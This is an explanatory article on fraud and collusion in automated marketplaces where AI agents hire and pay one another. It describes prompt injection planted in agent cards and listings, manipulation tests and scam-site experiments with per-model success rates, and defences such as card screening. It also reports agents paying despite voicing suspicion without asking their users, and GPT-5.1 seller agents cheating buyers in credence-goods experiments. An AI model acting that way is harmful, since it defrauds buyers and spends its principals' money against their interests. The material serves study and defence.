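# Rogue service providers and collusion among agents in automated service marketplaces

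## What an automated service marketplace is and where it relies on trust

An automated service marketplace is an online market where software agents hire and pay other agents for work. Agents are programs, usually built on a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), that search, bargain and pay on someone's behalf. They mostly trade digital goods and services, such as market data, web searches, images and computing time. The market can fail its customers if a seller takes their money and delivers nothing of value, or if sellers that should compete coordinate and charge too much.

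An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. A buyer agent looks for services, hires providers and pays them. A provider is an agent that sells a service, together with whoever runs it. A rogue provider takes payment without intending to deliver what it advertised. The operator runs the marketplace and sets its rules. Economists have long used "principal" and "agent" to describe any delegation, such as a client's to an asset manager. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that software extends the old problem of supervising a delegate to a whole chain of delegates. A firm delegates to an agent, the agent relies on a model, a wallet and a data vendor, and different companies may run each of these. Gong limits the field to systems that can create obligations, which may include a simple script that can spend money but excludes a chatbot that only explains a report.

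### One purchase, step by step

A buyer agent might hire a provider for $40 to clean its principal's customer dataset, which has duplicate entries, dates in several formats, and impossible ages. Honest work costs the provider $25, leaving a profit of $15. A worthless file, such as the same rows in a different order, costs $1 to produce and leaves a profit of $39. The provider therefore earns $24 more by cheating on a single sale.

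Before the buyer arrives, the provider registers by opening an account with the operator or adding itself to a public registry. It also publishes an agent card, a machine-readable profile of its identity, skills and terms. In an open registry, the card contains whatever the provider chose to write. During discovery, the buyer agent searches for data cleaning, reads the cards and picks a candidate. The two agents then negotiate the scope, deadline and price. Payment and delivery follow, and whichever side performs first takes the risk that the other will not. At acceptance, an evaluator (a person, a program or another agent) decides whether the file meets the terms. For very small purchases, the buyer agent often skips this stage and uses what arrived. Finally, the buyer leaves feedback, which later buyers read during discovery.

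Four technical standards cover parts of this sequence.

- MCP, the Model Context Protocol, connects an agent to outside tools and data, so it matters mainly when the agent looks for a tool and when it calls one.
- A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol, lets agents discover one another's skills, hand over tasks and return results.
- AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, separates a statement of what the buyer intends to purchase from the payment itself, so that someone can compare the two before money moves.
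- x402 handles payment over the web: a server answers a request with a price, the agent signs a transfer in a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to the dollar), and an intermediary called a facilitator submits the transfer to a blockchain.

These standards have spread quickly. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) counts more than 150 organisations supporting A2A, which reached version 1.0 in April 2026. But none of the four guarantees that the seller is honest or competent, or that the dataset comes back clean. An agent can find the provider through A2A, match the payment to its principal's intent, sign a valid x402 transfer, and still receive a file that has only been reshuffled. Gong lists "whether the service was delivered" among the things markets still need a way to establish. *A402* (2026) proposes building service execution into the payment channel, which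 plain x402 does not do. Sellers can lose out too. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines bug reports from 75 software projects and finds cases in which a server handed over finished work although the payment had never settled.

### What a buyer can check, and when

How much trust a purchase needs depends on when the buyer agent can judge its quality. The agent can judge some services before paying, as when an image seller shows a watermarked preview. Information is harder to judge in advance, because a seller who shows the whole answer has given the product away.

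Buyers can judge the quality of other services only after purchase. Once the cleaned dataset arrives, a short script can count the remaining duplicates and test whether every date has the same format. The reshuffled file would fail this check. But the provider may already have the $40 by then, so the check helps only if the buyer can still withhold the money, recover it or warn others.

Economists call the remaining class credence services, whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. A mechanic's advice to replace a part is a familiar example. Part of the cleaning job is also a credence service. If the provider deleted 300 customers as duplicates, it may be impossible to tell whether they really were duplicates without contacting them. The buyer may also never learn whether the dataset needed the expensive cleaning or only the cheap one. A clever rogue provider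 would get the date formats right, which the buyer can check, and skimp on the deletions.

### Fraud, collusion and the weight of the future

A provider that wants later sales may stay honest even when it could cheat. How strongly those sales restrain it depends on its discount factor, the weight, between 0 and 1, that it puts on the next period's profit relative to this period's. At a monthly discount factor of 0.9, a dollar next month is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar the month after is worth 81 cents.

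Suppose the data cleaner sells one job per period, and that once a buyer catches it cheating nobody hires it again. With a discount factor of δ, honest work forever is worth 15 + 15δ + 15δ² + …, or 15/(1 − δ). Cheating brings in $39 once. Honesty is at least as profitable when 15/(1 − δ) is at least 39, which requires δ to be at least 24/39, or about 0.62. If buyers catch only half of the bad files, the threshold rises to about 0.76. If they catch none, as may happen with a credence service, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The calculation also assumes that an exposed cheat cannot return under a new name, which is optimistic for software.

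A single seller can commit fraud by delivering a bad file, whereas collusion takes several sellers and can harm a buyer even when the file is perfect. The harm is measured against the competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. Suppose that price is $30 for the cleaning job and every provider charges $40. The collusion is tacit if the providers' pricing programs have adapted to one another without any agreement or message, and none cuts its price because earlier cuts brought retaliation. It is explicit if the agents exchanged messages, made a deal or answer to a common owner. In both cases the buyer overpays by $10, and inspecting the dataset will not reveal the overcharge.

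A higher discount factor, meaning that providers give more weight to future profits, reduces the risk of fraud but increases the risk of collusion. A provider that cares about next month's sales has a reason not to deliver poor work today. It also has a reason not to undercut its rivals, since a price war would reduce the same future profits.

### The threats researchers expected

Researchers described these dangers before there was much trade between agents to observe. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Virtual Agent Economies* that an economy of agents would emerge without anyone designing it, as agents multiplied and standards such as A2A and MCP let them deal with one another. They also expected it to be "permeable", meaning that money and harm would pass freely between it and the ordinary economy. Keeping the two apart would take coordination among many parties, none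 of which controls the boundary. If an agent learns to exploit others' weaknesses in a permeable economy rather than a sealed test market, it commits real fraud.

They argue conceptually, without market data, but make fairly definite predictions. One is that a good reputation system could restrain deceit by making long-term standing worth more than the immediate gain, the same condition as the inequality in the cleaning job example. Another is that people with weaker agents would get worse deals.

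Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (the title stands for "systematization of knowledge"), mapped the range of threats in a survey of agent commerce and finance. They sort them under five headings:

- agent integrity, where someone corrupts the agent's decisions, for instance by prompt injection (text planted in a listing or message that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction);
- transaction authorization, where the agent spends in ways its principal never approved;
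- inter-agent trust, which takes in false identities, manipulated negotiations and collusion;
- market manipulation;
- regulatory compliance, including money laundering.

Across these headings, the survey describes 12 ways a fault in one part of the system causes damage in another. In one, a party that controls many accounts builds false trust and then uses it to influence the market. In another, dishonest evaluators approve bad work so that a provider can collect payment from escrow, where a third party holds the money until the work is accepted. None of the eight protocols and interfaces that Mao and colleagues compared, including MCP, AP2 and x402, covers all five headings.

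The survey is more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for estimating how often it has. Its database search supplied only 37 of the works it draws on. The other 105 came from following references and from deliberately adding protocol documents, industry reports and similar sources. Mao and colleagues rate three of the 12 routes as more speculative, including the one through dishonest evaluators.

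### How much of this trade exists

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the prediction about weaker agents with real people and real belongings. In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees $100 each and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without human approval. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In the one whose deals were carried out, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

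Every agent in that copy ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In two of the others, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People represented by Haiku hardly noticed their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, participants rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

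That last finding matters for any safeguard that relies on customers complaining. But the participants had little chance to deliver a worthless file, because they were colleagues trading goods rather than services, and they handed the goods over in person. The comparison between models also comes from the mixed markets, where nobody carried out the deals.

In a harsher test, *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models a wallet of real money and 80 purchasing tasks with simulated sellers. Payments went through x402 and were final, whatever the seller delivered. Nine of the 12 models fell for a seller's trap at least once. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Results ranged from Claude Opus 5.5, which refused all nine such requests it received, to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which paid all nine.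 Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway the models were tested through. They report only one run per model and task, so small differences in the ranking deserve little weight. The traps were simple, and an agent could have avoided most of them by checking its own receipts and the listed price.

Public demonstrations have gone further and used working sellers. The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) describes an agent that prepared a sample marketing campaign by buying social media research from one provider and eight images from another, in nine payments. The sellers verified the agent's signed payment voucher before they delivered, which protects the seller. At an event in Abu Dhabi, agents bought coffee and paid one another for services. The day's transactions came to a little over $1,000, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents start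 spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026).

Permanent marketplaces exist too. Agentverse, a platform from the company Fetch.ai, combines search, messaging and payments with a registry of more than 36,000 agents, according to Dey and Viradecha. In June 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where agents hire each other and settle payments, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that in mid-May 2026, one directory tracked 1,853 servers that charge through x402 and another listed 767 services. The largest numbers come from ERC-8004, a blockchain standard that, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), has separate registries for identity, client feedback and independent checks of work. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities under it in August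 2026. But having an identity doesn't mean an agent is a working business. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) found retrievable structured profiles for only 72 of the first 10,000 identities.

Payment counts need the same caution. Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million x402 payments in 30 days on Base, a blockchain associated with Coinbase, and concluded that an active market had formed, but they did not establish who controlled the sending and receiving wallets. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, which covers the 280 days to late June 2026, before Jin's month begins. Of 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, they classed 21% as fictitious because the money went back to the same wallet or circulated in a closed group. Another 64% stayed inside clusters of linked wallets. These payments are not evidence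 of independent buyers and sellers, but Ling and colleagues do not call them fake, because a platform that holds wallets for its customers could produce the same pattern.

Only $187,861 could be traced to an identifiable service. The true volume of independent trade lies between that and $20.3 million, a range too wide to support many conclusions. The data on sellers are clearer. Coinbase's catalogue advertised 25,163 paid resources on Base from 811 distinct payees, only 249 of which had ever earned at least $10.

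The live payments are also tiny. Jin's average was 5.5 cents, so the $40 cleaning job is about 700 times the size of a typical purchase. Carefully checking a 5.5-cent purchase can easily cost more than the loss it would prevent. In Chen and colleagues' separate set of research tasks with live data, Claude Fable 5.2 spent less than a cent per question on data and $2.20 on its own computation. There is so far little live trade to learn from in jobs around $40, where an inspection or a dispute might be worth its cost.

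## How fake providers get found and chosen

A rogue provider can get paid only if a buyer agent finds it and chooses it over honest rivals. Both steps depend heavily on what the provider writes about itself.

### Getting onto the list

A rogue provider can attract buyers by impersonating a seller they already trust. For example, a rogue data-cleaning service could copy an established firm's name and description into its own agent card, or register under a name easily confused with the firm's. It could also trade under its own name and claim skills it lacks. A2A lets anyone who owns a web domain publish a card there, so none of these methods requires a break-in. An attacker who breaks into a legitimate firm's site can also replace the genuine card and benefit from the firm's reputation.

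*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes ten ways to manipulate a card. Three influence the choice of provider: planted instructions, inflated claims of superiority, and text aimed at an automated safety check. Three misrepresent the provider's abilities, by advertising work it doesn't do, adding skills unrelated to its stated business, or listing skills that look harmless separately but are dangerous together. The other four hide the problem with look-alike characters, long filler, misleading links or missing information.

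To find out how common malicious agent cards are, researchers requested a card from 36.1 million web domains and received 310 valid ones. Two reviewers read them all and classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent. Its publisher had inserted an instruction into otherwise ordinary marketing copy to make the agent the top recommendation in its field.

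One in 310 is reassuring, but the reviewers judged only the text, so they would have passed a provider that had a sober, well-written card and no intention of doing the work.

The software that carries listings to buyers also has weaknesses. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reports 33 vulnerabilities in CoralOS (a server for coordinating agents), Fetch.ai's agent framework and Google's AP2. In three of them, the software accepts registry or marketplace content without checking its integrity, and in another three it takes the payment address from an untrusted source. A smarter buyer agent doesn't remove these flaws, because they are in the software around it. Louck demonstrated most of the CoralOS flaws on running systems but established most of the others by analysing code, so the count doesn't measure actual thefts.

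Whether an agent obeys text planted in a listing depends on the model. Louck ran 1,440 trials of this kind of prompt injection on eight models. GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash and Mistral did what the attacker wanted in 99% to 100% of trials, GPT-4o in 68% and Llama 3.3 70B in 10%. Two Claude models and Gemini Pro never did. Most of these models are now old, so the results apply more to cheap agents still in service than to the latest ones.

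### Fake shops in AI answers

The best-documented real cases come from retail, where AI assistants find sellers by searching the web. Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer, went into administration in January 2026 and became part of Next. Its website disappeared, but shoppers kept looking for it, and scammers put up copies.

In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT citing these copies, along with fake versions of the furnishings chain Dunelm, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026). ChatGPT cited them in response to an ordinary request for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags, Landymore reported in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams*. The sites had official-sounding addresses and discounts of up to 80%. They accepted orders, delivered nothing and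 stole payment details, according to TechSpot's *PSA*.

Anna Jones of Ask Silver speculated that someone might have "poisoned" the model by getting false pages into the data it relies on. But OpenAI responded by removing the sites from ChatGPT's search index, which suggests that ChatGPT may simply have found them in a live search.

In November 2026, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reported that the data company Spokeo had found 65 online stores imitating 60 brands. The fake Converse store, for instance, used converseshop.us.com instead of converse.com. When researchers at Podqi, which monitors for intellectual property infringement, asked Perplexity where to buy Stussy clothing, it sent them to a fake store and called it the official one.

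CBS News reported that more than 18% of chatbot answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid site. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) gave lower figures from Podqi's research: 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini, on questions about 151 brands. The higher figure presumably uses a broader definition of a bad site. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% made no comment and 9% warned the shopper away. Podqi has a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

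These cases involve bad recommendations, not payments by agents. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports that people who ordered from the fake shops lost money, but it gives no number, and those people placed the orders themselves. CBS News' headline is about shopping agents, but the article reports no purchase by one. A person using a chatbot still sees the web address before paying and has a chance to notice that something is wrong, but loses that chance when an agent has permission to pay.

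### What makes an agent pick one provider

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) tested what happens when agents choose businesses themselves. In its simulated market, which Microsoft released in October 2025, each customer's agent searched a directory, messaged businesses' agents, received offers and paid for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the team ran it once with Mexican restaurants and once with contractors.

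Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A business's agent knew its own prices and extras, so the customer's agent had to ask. Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P

where V is what the customer's need is worth to them, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and P is the price. They set V at twice the average price of the items. For a data-cleaning job with an average price of $40, V would be $80. Hiring a competent provider at $40 would then leave the customer $40 better off, while hiring a useless one would leave them $40 worse off.

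The researchers tested nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three smaller open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B). All are at least a year old, and their makers have since released stronger models. When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

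In the restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Competition from many honest providers is therefore weak protection if the agent never contacts most of them.

To test manipulation, the researchers varied a business's description in six ways:

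- an honest description, for comparison;
- false credentials, such as awards the business never won;
- invented popularity and customer praise;
- false alarms about the safety of competitors;
- a basic prompt injection promoting the business;
- a stronger prompt injection, framed as an emergency, that warned agents away from its rivals.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted them, though the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. False credentials and invented popularity also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-14B completed too few payments for its results to mean much.

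Every model favored the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely taking the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage and say that this rewards speed over quality. The gap was smallest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which best resisted manipulation, took the first offer every time.

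A rogue provider is well placed to exploit the advantage of early offers, because it can quote a price without first working out what the job would cost. The ratio compares early offers with late ones, but it doesn't measure how much worse an early offer can be and still win. An operator could reduce the advantage by collecting offers until a deadline and showing them all at once, though Bansal and colleagues did not test this.

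### Newer models and false bargains

A test from November 2026 suggests that planted instructions have become much less effective, while false numbers still work. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* describes 6,156 simulated shopping trips by nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On each trip, the model saw ten invented listings for a Christmas present. One listing contained a hidden instruction for AI agents to choose it, and the models chose it only 14 times.

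On about half the trips, another listing was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price a fifth to a quarter of what other sellers charged. On a real platform, the seller would first have to buy or forge those reviews. The agents bought the fake on 37% of these trips. Claude Opus never bought it in 360 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon bought it in 16% of attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 22%. The cheaper models generally bought it more often, up to 60% of the time for Claude Haiku.

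In 315 cases, the agents wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of them they bought the fake anyway. They could have asked the shopper a question first, but never asked about the deal they doubted. The share of fakes was 19% when the shopper stated no preference and rose to 53% when the shopper asked for the best value.

Agents also bought the fake more often when it came first in the list (65% of the time) than when it came anywhere else (34%). In Magentic Marketplace, the stronger models had shown almost no preference for the top of the list, but they were choosing among only three identical businesses. A single author ran the later test, using invented listings and bypassing any checks that the companies build into their shopping apps. However, it included the top models, which most of the other experiments leave out.

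### Which frauds still work

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on reconstructions of 363 scam websites in 26 languages. They started from sites reported by victims, watchdogs and authorities, then rebuilt the missing pages so that an agent could continue to a simulated payment, download or login. Every site showed at least one clear warning sign before that last step. The agents began on the site, so the experiment doesn't test how they would find it and starts roughly where the Russell & Bromley story ends.

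Wu and colleagues counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step, whatever it said about the site. GPT-5.6 Luna was deceived in 11% of attempts, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8 Flash in 18% each, Kimi K3 in 23%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 35%. The same agents completed 94% to 100% of comparable tasks on legitimate sites, so general caution doesn't explain the low deception rates.

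The table covers all 14 categories of fraud in the experiment. The averages give each model equal weight.

| Fraud | What happens | Average deceived | Lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Promises implausible returns | 34% | 11–58% |
| Non-delivery | Sells something the seller cannot or will not supply | 31% | 16–49% |
| Subscription trap | Hides a recurring charge | 26% | 12–38% |
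| Payment diversion | Sends payment to a private account | 22% | 10–39% |
| Withdrawal fee | Holds back a payout until the victim pays more | 21% | 8–38% |
| Task or job | Requires a payment before paid work | 20% | 0–48% |
| Charity | Misrepresents where donations go | 19% | 0–50% |
| Advance fee | Adds a new fee before releasing goods or a loan | 17% | 10–27% |
| Impersonation | Borrows the name of a brand or authority | 14% | 10–23% |
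| Fake endorsement | Invents reviews or famous supporters | 12% | 6–28% |
| Prize | Charges a fee or collects data to release a prize | 9% | 3–19% |
| Malicious download | Uses a false alarm or disguised software | 8% | 5–16% |
| Credential phishing | Collects logins or card details | 7% | 4–10% |
| Wallet access | Seeks control of a crypto wallet or account | 7% | 4–17% |

Non-delivery, the scheme characteristic of rogue providers, has the second-highest success rate. Agents went ahead in 28% of scams that involved a payment but only 2% of those that involved credentials, card details or wallet access. The most successful sites looked like ordinary businesses asking for an ordinary payment. Thirteen sites deceived all six models, while 186 deceived none.

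In 45% of the cases where an agent was deceived, it had first mentioned a specific risk. One agent questioned paying a rental deposit into a private individual's account, then sent the $150 anyway, even though the site stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent. Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually cited the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as approval for fees the user didn't know about.

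When Wu and colleagues instead asked the agents directly whether a site was legitimate, the agents identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them. Adding a one-sentence warning to the user's request that some websites may be scams reduced deception on payment tasks from 34% to 2% across the three models that received it, while completion of legitimate tasks dropped by three percentage points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

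That fix is simple and impressive, but the experiment favours it because the researchers made sure that every site had a warning sign to find. On about half the sites, they had to add the decisive sign themselves. A real provider that plans to deliver nothing can have a page with no warning signs. Most of the six models are also their makers' faster, cheaper versions, and Claude Opus's record with the fake bargains suggests that some top models would do better.

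### Defences before hiring

A2A includes an optional signature for agent cards. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular cryptographic key published the card and that nobody has altered it since. This can expose an attacker who tampers with an honest firm's card without having the firm's key. But it doesn't show that the card's claims are true, so a data cleaner that merely reorders rows can still validly sign a card promising flawless work.

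Signatures don't stop impostors from using confusingly similar names. An impostor can sign its card with its own key under a look-alike domain, and the card, key and domain will all match. To know which domain or key belongs to the real firm, the buyer agent also needs a trusted directory or a check of the merchant's legal identity.

An operator can supply some of that knowledge by running a controlled registry, in which it reviews each listing before publication and ties the payment address to a verified provider. This would have closed some of the gaps Louck found, but a provider can still rewrite its card after passing a one-time review. Louck also built a protective program that sits between the agent and the platform and checks, among other things, that registry content is intact. In tests against Louck's own attacks, the program blocked four of the five classes of software flaw and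 only warned about the fifth. It cannot judge whether a description is misleading.

The buyer agent can also treat every listing as untrusted text, checking its claims and never following instructions in it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a screening system called SecCard that does this. It checks the listing's format, then applies fixed rules that look for warning signs such as disguised characters. A separate language model then reads the listing for deception. That model has no memory and no access to tools, so a planted instruction might fool it but could not make it spend money.

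The researchers tested the language-model stage on 600 altered cards, made by adding manipulations to 60 harmless real ones. The best screening model, GPT-5.5, caught 97% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. It did less well on the 310 cards from the web, where it caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones but also flagged 14 harmless ones, more than a third of all the cards it flagged.

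Detection depends heavily on the screening model. On 260 artificial cards, detection rates ranged from 92.3% with GPT-5.5 to 25.8% with Mistral Nemo, a small open model. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught every bad card in the web sample, but it also flagged nearly half the harmless ones. An operator that blocked every flagged card would shut out many honest providers.

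## Payment for work that is missing, inferior or unnecessary

Once a buyer agent has hired a provider, the provider can cheat it in four ways. For the data-cleaning job, suppose the provider sells two services. A full clean sells for $40 and costs $25 to perform. A basic clean, which fixes the dates and the impossible ages but doesn't look for duplicate customers, sells for $20 and costs $10. In every row below, the provider charges $40.

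| Fraud | What the dataset needs | What the provider does | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-delivery | Full clean | Sends back the same rows in a new order, for $1 | $39 |
| Under-provision | Full clean | Basic clean | $30 |
| Over-provision | Basic clean | Full clean | $15 |
| Overcharging | Basic clean | Basic clean, billed as a full one | $30 |

An honest provider would earn $15 on a full clean and $10 on a basic one, so over-provision adds only $5 to the provider's profit. The buyer gets a good file but overpays by $20, $15 of which goes on unneeded work. Overcharging also costs the buyer $20, but the provider keeps all of it, so none is wasted on unneeded work.

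A provider does the same work and sends the same bill whether it under-provides or overcharges. The only difference is what the dataset needed, so a buyer that can't assess its own data can't tell which has happened. Under-provision also includes answering with a cheaper AI model than the one advertised.

### A market where only the seller can diagnose the problem

A standard economic model of credence services predicts which of these frauds a seller will choose. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses this model to test language-model agents.

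Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be serious or minor, and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. An expensive treatment solves either kind and costs the seller 6, while a cheap treatment solves only the minor kind and costs 2. Each seller posts a price for each treatment, in whole numbers. After a buyer picks a seller, the seller diagnoses the problem, perfectly and at no cost. The buyer must then accept whatever treatment the seller gives and pay whichever of the two prices it charges. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6, and a seller with no customers gets nothing.

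With no rules, the seller's most profitable choice is always to give the cheap treatment and charge the expensive price, p. A buyer who expects this has a one-in-two chance of getting 10 and pays p either way, so the purchase is worth

½ × 10 − p = 5 − p

The buyer enters only if the expected payoff is at least 1.6, so the price p can be at most 3.4, or 3 in whole numbers. Sellers won't charge 2, because that only covers the cost of the cheap treatment. At a price of 3, every buyer with a serious problem pays for a treatment that doesn't fix it. Each seller earns 1 and each buyer earns 2 on average, for a total of 12 across the four pairs.

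If the buyer can verify which treatment it received, the seller has to charge the matching price, so it will favour whichever treatment has the larger markup. At prices of 4 and 7, the cheap treatment earns it 2 and the expensive one earns it 1, so every buyer gets the cheap one. At prices of 3 and 8, every buyer gets the expensive one. At 3 and 7, both treatments earn the seller 1, so it gains nothing by lying, and the model assumes it is then honest. The buyer pays 5 on average and always has its problem solved, which leaves it with 5. It could get at most 3 from a seller who always gives the expensive treatment and at most 2 from one who always gives the cheap treatment, so sellers with equal markups win all the customers.

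Under liability, by contrast, the seller must solve the problem but may still charge the expensive price for the cheap treatment, and buyers expect it to. Correct treatment costs 4 on average, so competition brings the expensive price down to 5. Buyers pay this price for either treatment, so the remaining "overcharging" is a flat fee. The seller again earns 1 and the buyer 5.

Verification and liability each raise the total from 12 to 24 because every problem gets solved. Correct treatment creates 10 − 4 = 6 per buyer, while giving everyone the cheap treatment creates only 5 − 2 = 3. Prices only determine how buyers and sellers split the total.

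For the cleaning job, verification would be a reliable log of which clean the provider ran. Liability would be an enforceable duty to fix the file, perhaps backed by a warranty or bond. However, the model makes liability look more effective than it may be, because it assumes that someone can tell whether the problem is gone. Buyers in the model can tell from their own earnings, but the owner of a cleaned dataset may not be able to.

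### What GPT-5.1 agents did in that market

Erlei and Meub gave all eight roles to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. They told one group of sellers to maximise their own payoff, a second to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, and a third to maximise the two sides' combined payoff. They gave a fourth group no objective. They ran 50 simulations of single-round markets for each combination of objective and rules.

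Without rules, most of these markets collapsed. Sellers with no objective posted average prices of 5 and 8, far above the predicted 3, and no buyer came. Only the combined-payoff sellers attracted customers, at prices of 2 and 6 that at best covered their costs. Each seller had to state how it would treat every buyer, even if none came. Those with no objective, and those told to maximise their own payoff, always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Sellers with the other two objectives planned almost no fraud.

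When buyers could verify the treatment, they chose the wrong offer according to the model, following the lower prices rather than the sellers' incentives. Own-payoff sellers posted prices of 5 and 9, which have equal markups and should signal honesty. That offer is worth 3 to the buyer if the seller is honest, but no buyer accepted it. Sellers with no objective posted 4 and 7, which gave them a reason to under-provide and made the offer worth only 1, less than staying out. Every buyer accepted it. The buyers who rejected the equal markups were lucky, because own-payoff sellers planned widespread cheating even when they had nothing to gain from it.

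Liability brought every buyer into the market, but sellers given no objective or told to maximise their own payoff charged 8 rather than the predicted 5, leaving buyers with 2 instead of 5. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, had similarly found that all buyers entered under liability and that every type of seller overcharged except those told to care about fairness.

Erlei and Meub then let the same eight agents trade for 16 rounds, with 15 simulated markets per condition. They left out liability, which had already solved the participation problem. Prices dropped over the first few rounds and most buyers entered, but the fraud continued. The table gives results for markets without rules in which buyers couldn't recognise individual sellers. The last row comes from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), who ran nearly the same experiment on people.

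| Sellers | Under-provision | Over-provision | Overcharging | Average price paid | Buyers per active seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 99.8% | 0% | 61.5% | 4.66 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 0% | 99.4% | 3.95 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 1.7% | 25.9% | 3.8% | 4.37 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.1, combined payoff | 6.4% | 8.9% | 7.1% | 3.43 | 3.5 |
| People | 73% | 8% | 79% | 5.35 | 1.5 |

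At an average price of 4.66, always getting the cheap treatment is worth about 0.3 to a buyer, compared with 1.6 for staying out of the market. The agent buyers still bought once the price looked low enough, and they tended to concentrate on one seller. Human buyers spread their purchases across more sellers and paid more. Human sellers cheated often, but agent sellers cheated either almost always or almost never.

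Human sellers also responded better to safeguards. When buyers could both verify the treatment and recognise sellers they had dealt with before, under-provision fell from 73% to 36% among human sellers but stayed above 99% among GPT-5.1 sellers with no objective. The experiment had no public ratings, so buyers could rely only on their own past dealings with a seller. Recognition without verification reduced under-provision to 87% among GPT-5.1 sellers with no objective, and made no difference among those told to maximise their own payoff.

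The income figures are less dependable than the fraud rates. Erlei and Meub conclude that verification often lowers total income in agent markets. For sellers with no objective, it fell from 14.6 to 8.0 per round. But these sellers gave almost everyone the cheap treatment with or without verification, so a purchase solved the problem only when the problem was minor. The published averages imply that the problem was minor in about 63% of purchases without verification and 40% with it, although the design called for 50% in each. Much of the fall in income may therefore come from an unlucky mix of problems. Comparisons of efficiency with the human experiment have a different flaw, because human sellers without customers also received 1.6, which changes the baseline.

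Changing the seller's objective reduced fraud far more than either safeguard did, but the provider writes that objective, and a rogue provider has no reason to ask for fairness. Sellers that pursued the combined payoff also lost about $60 per market over the 16 rounds. Fairness looks more sustainable, since fair sellers earned 0.85 per round with verification, compared with 0.54 for sellers that pursued their own payoff. Honest work can therefore be more profitable when buyers can see what they got. These results come from a single model, GPT-5.1, and a stronger buyer agent might work out the incentives it missed.

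### Sales of things the seller doesn't have

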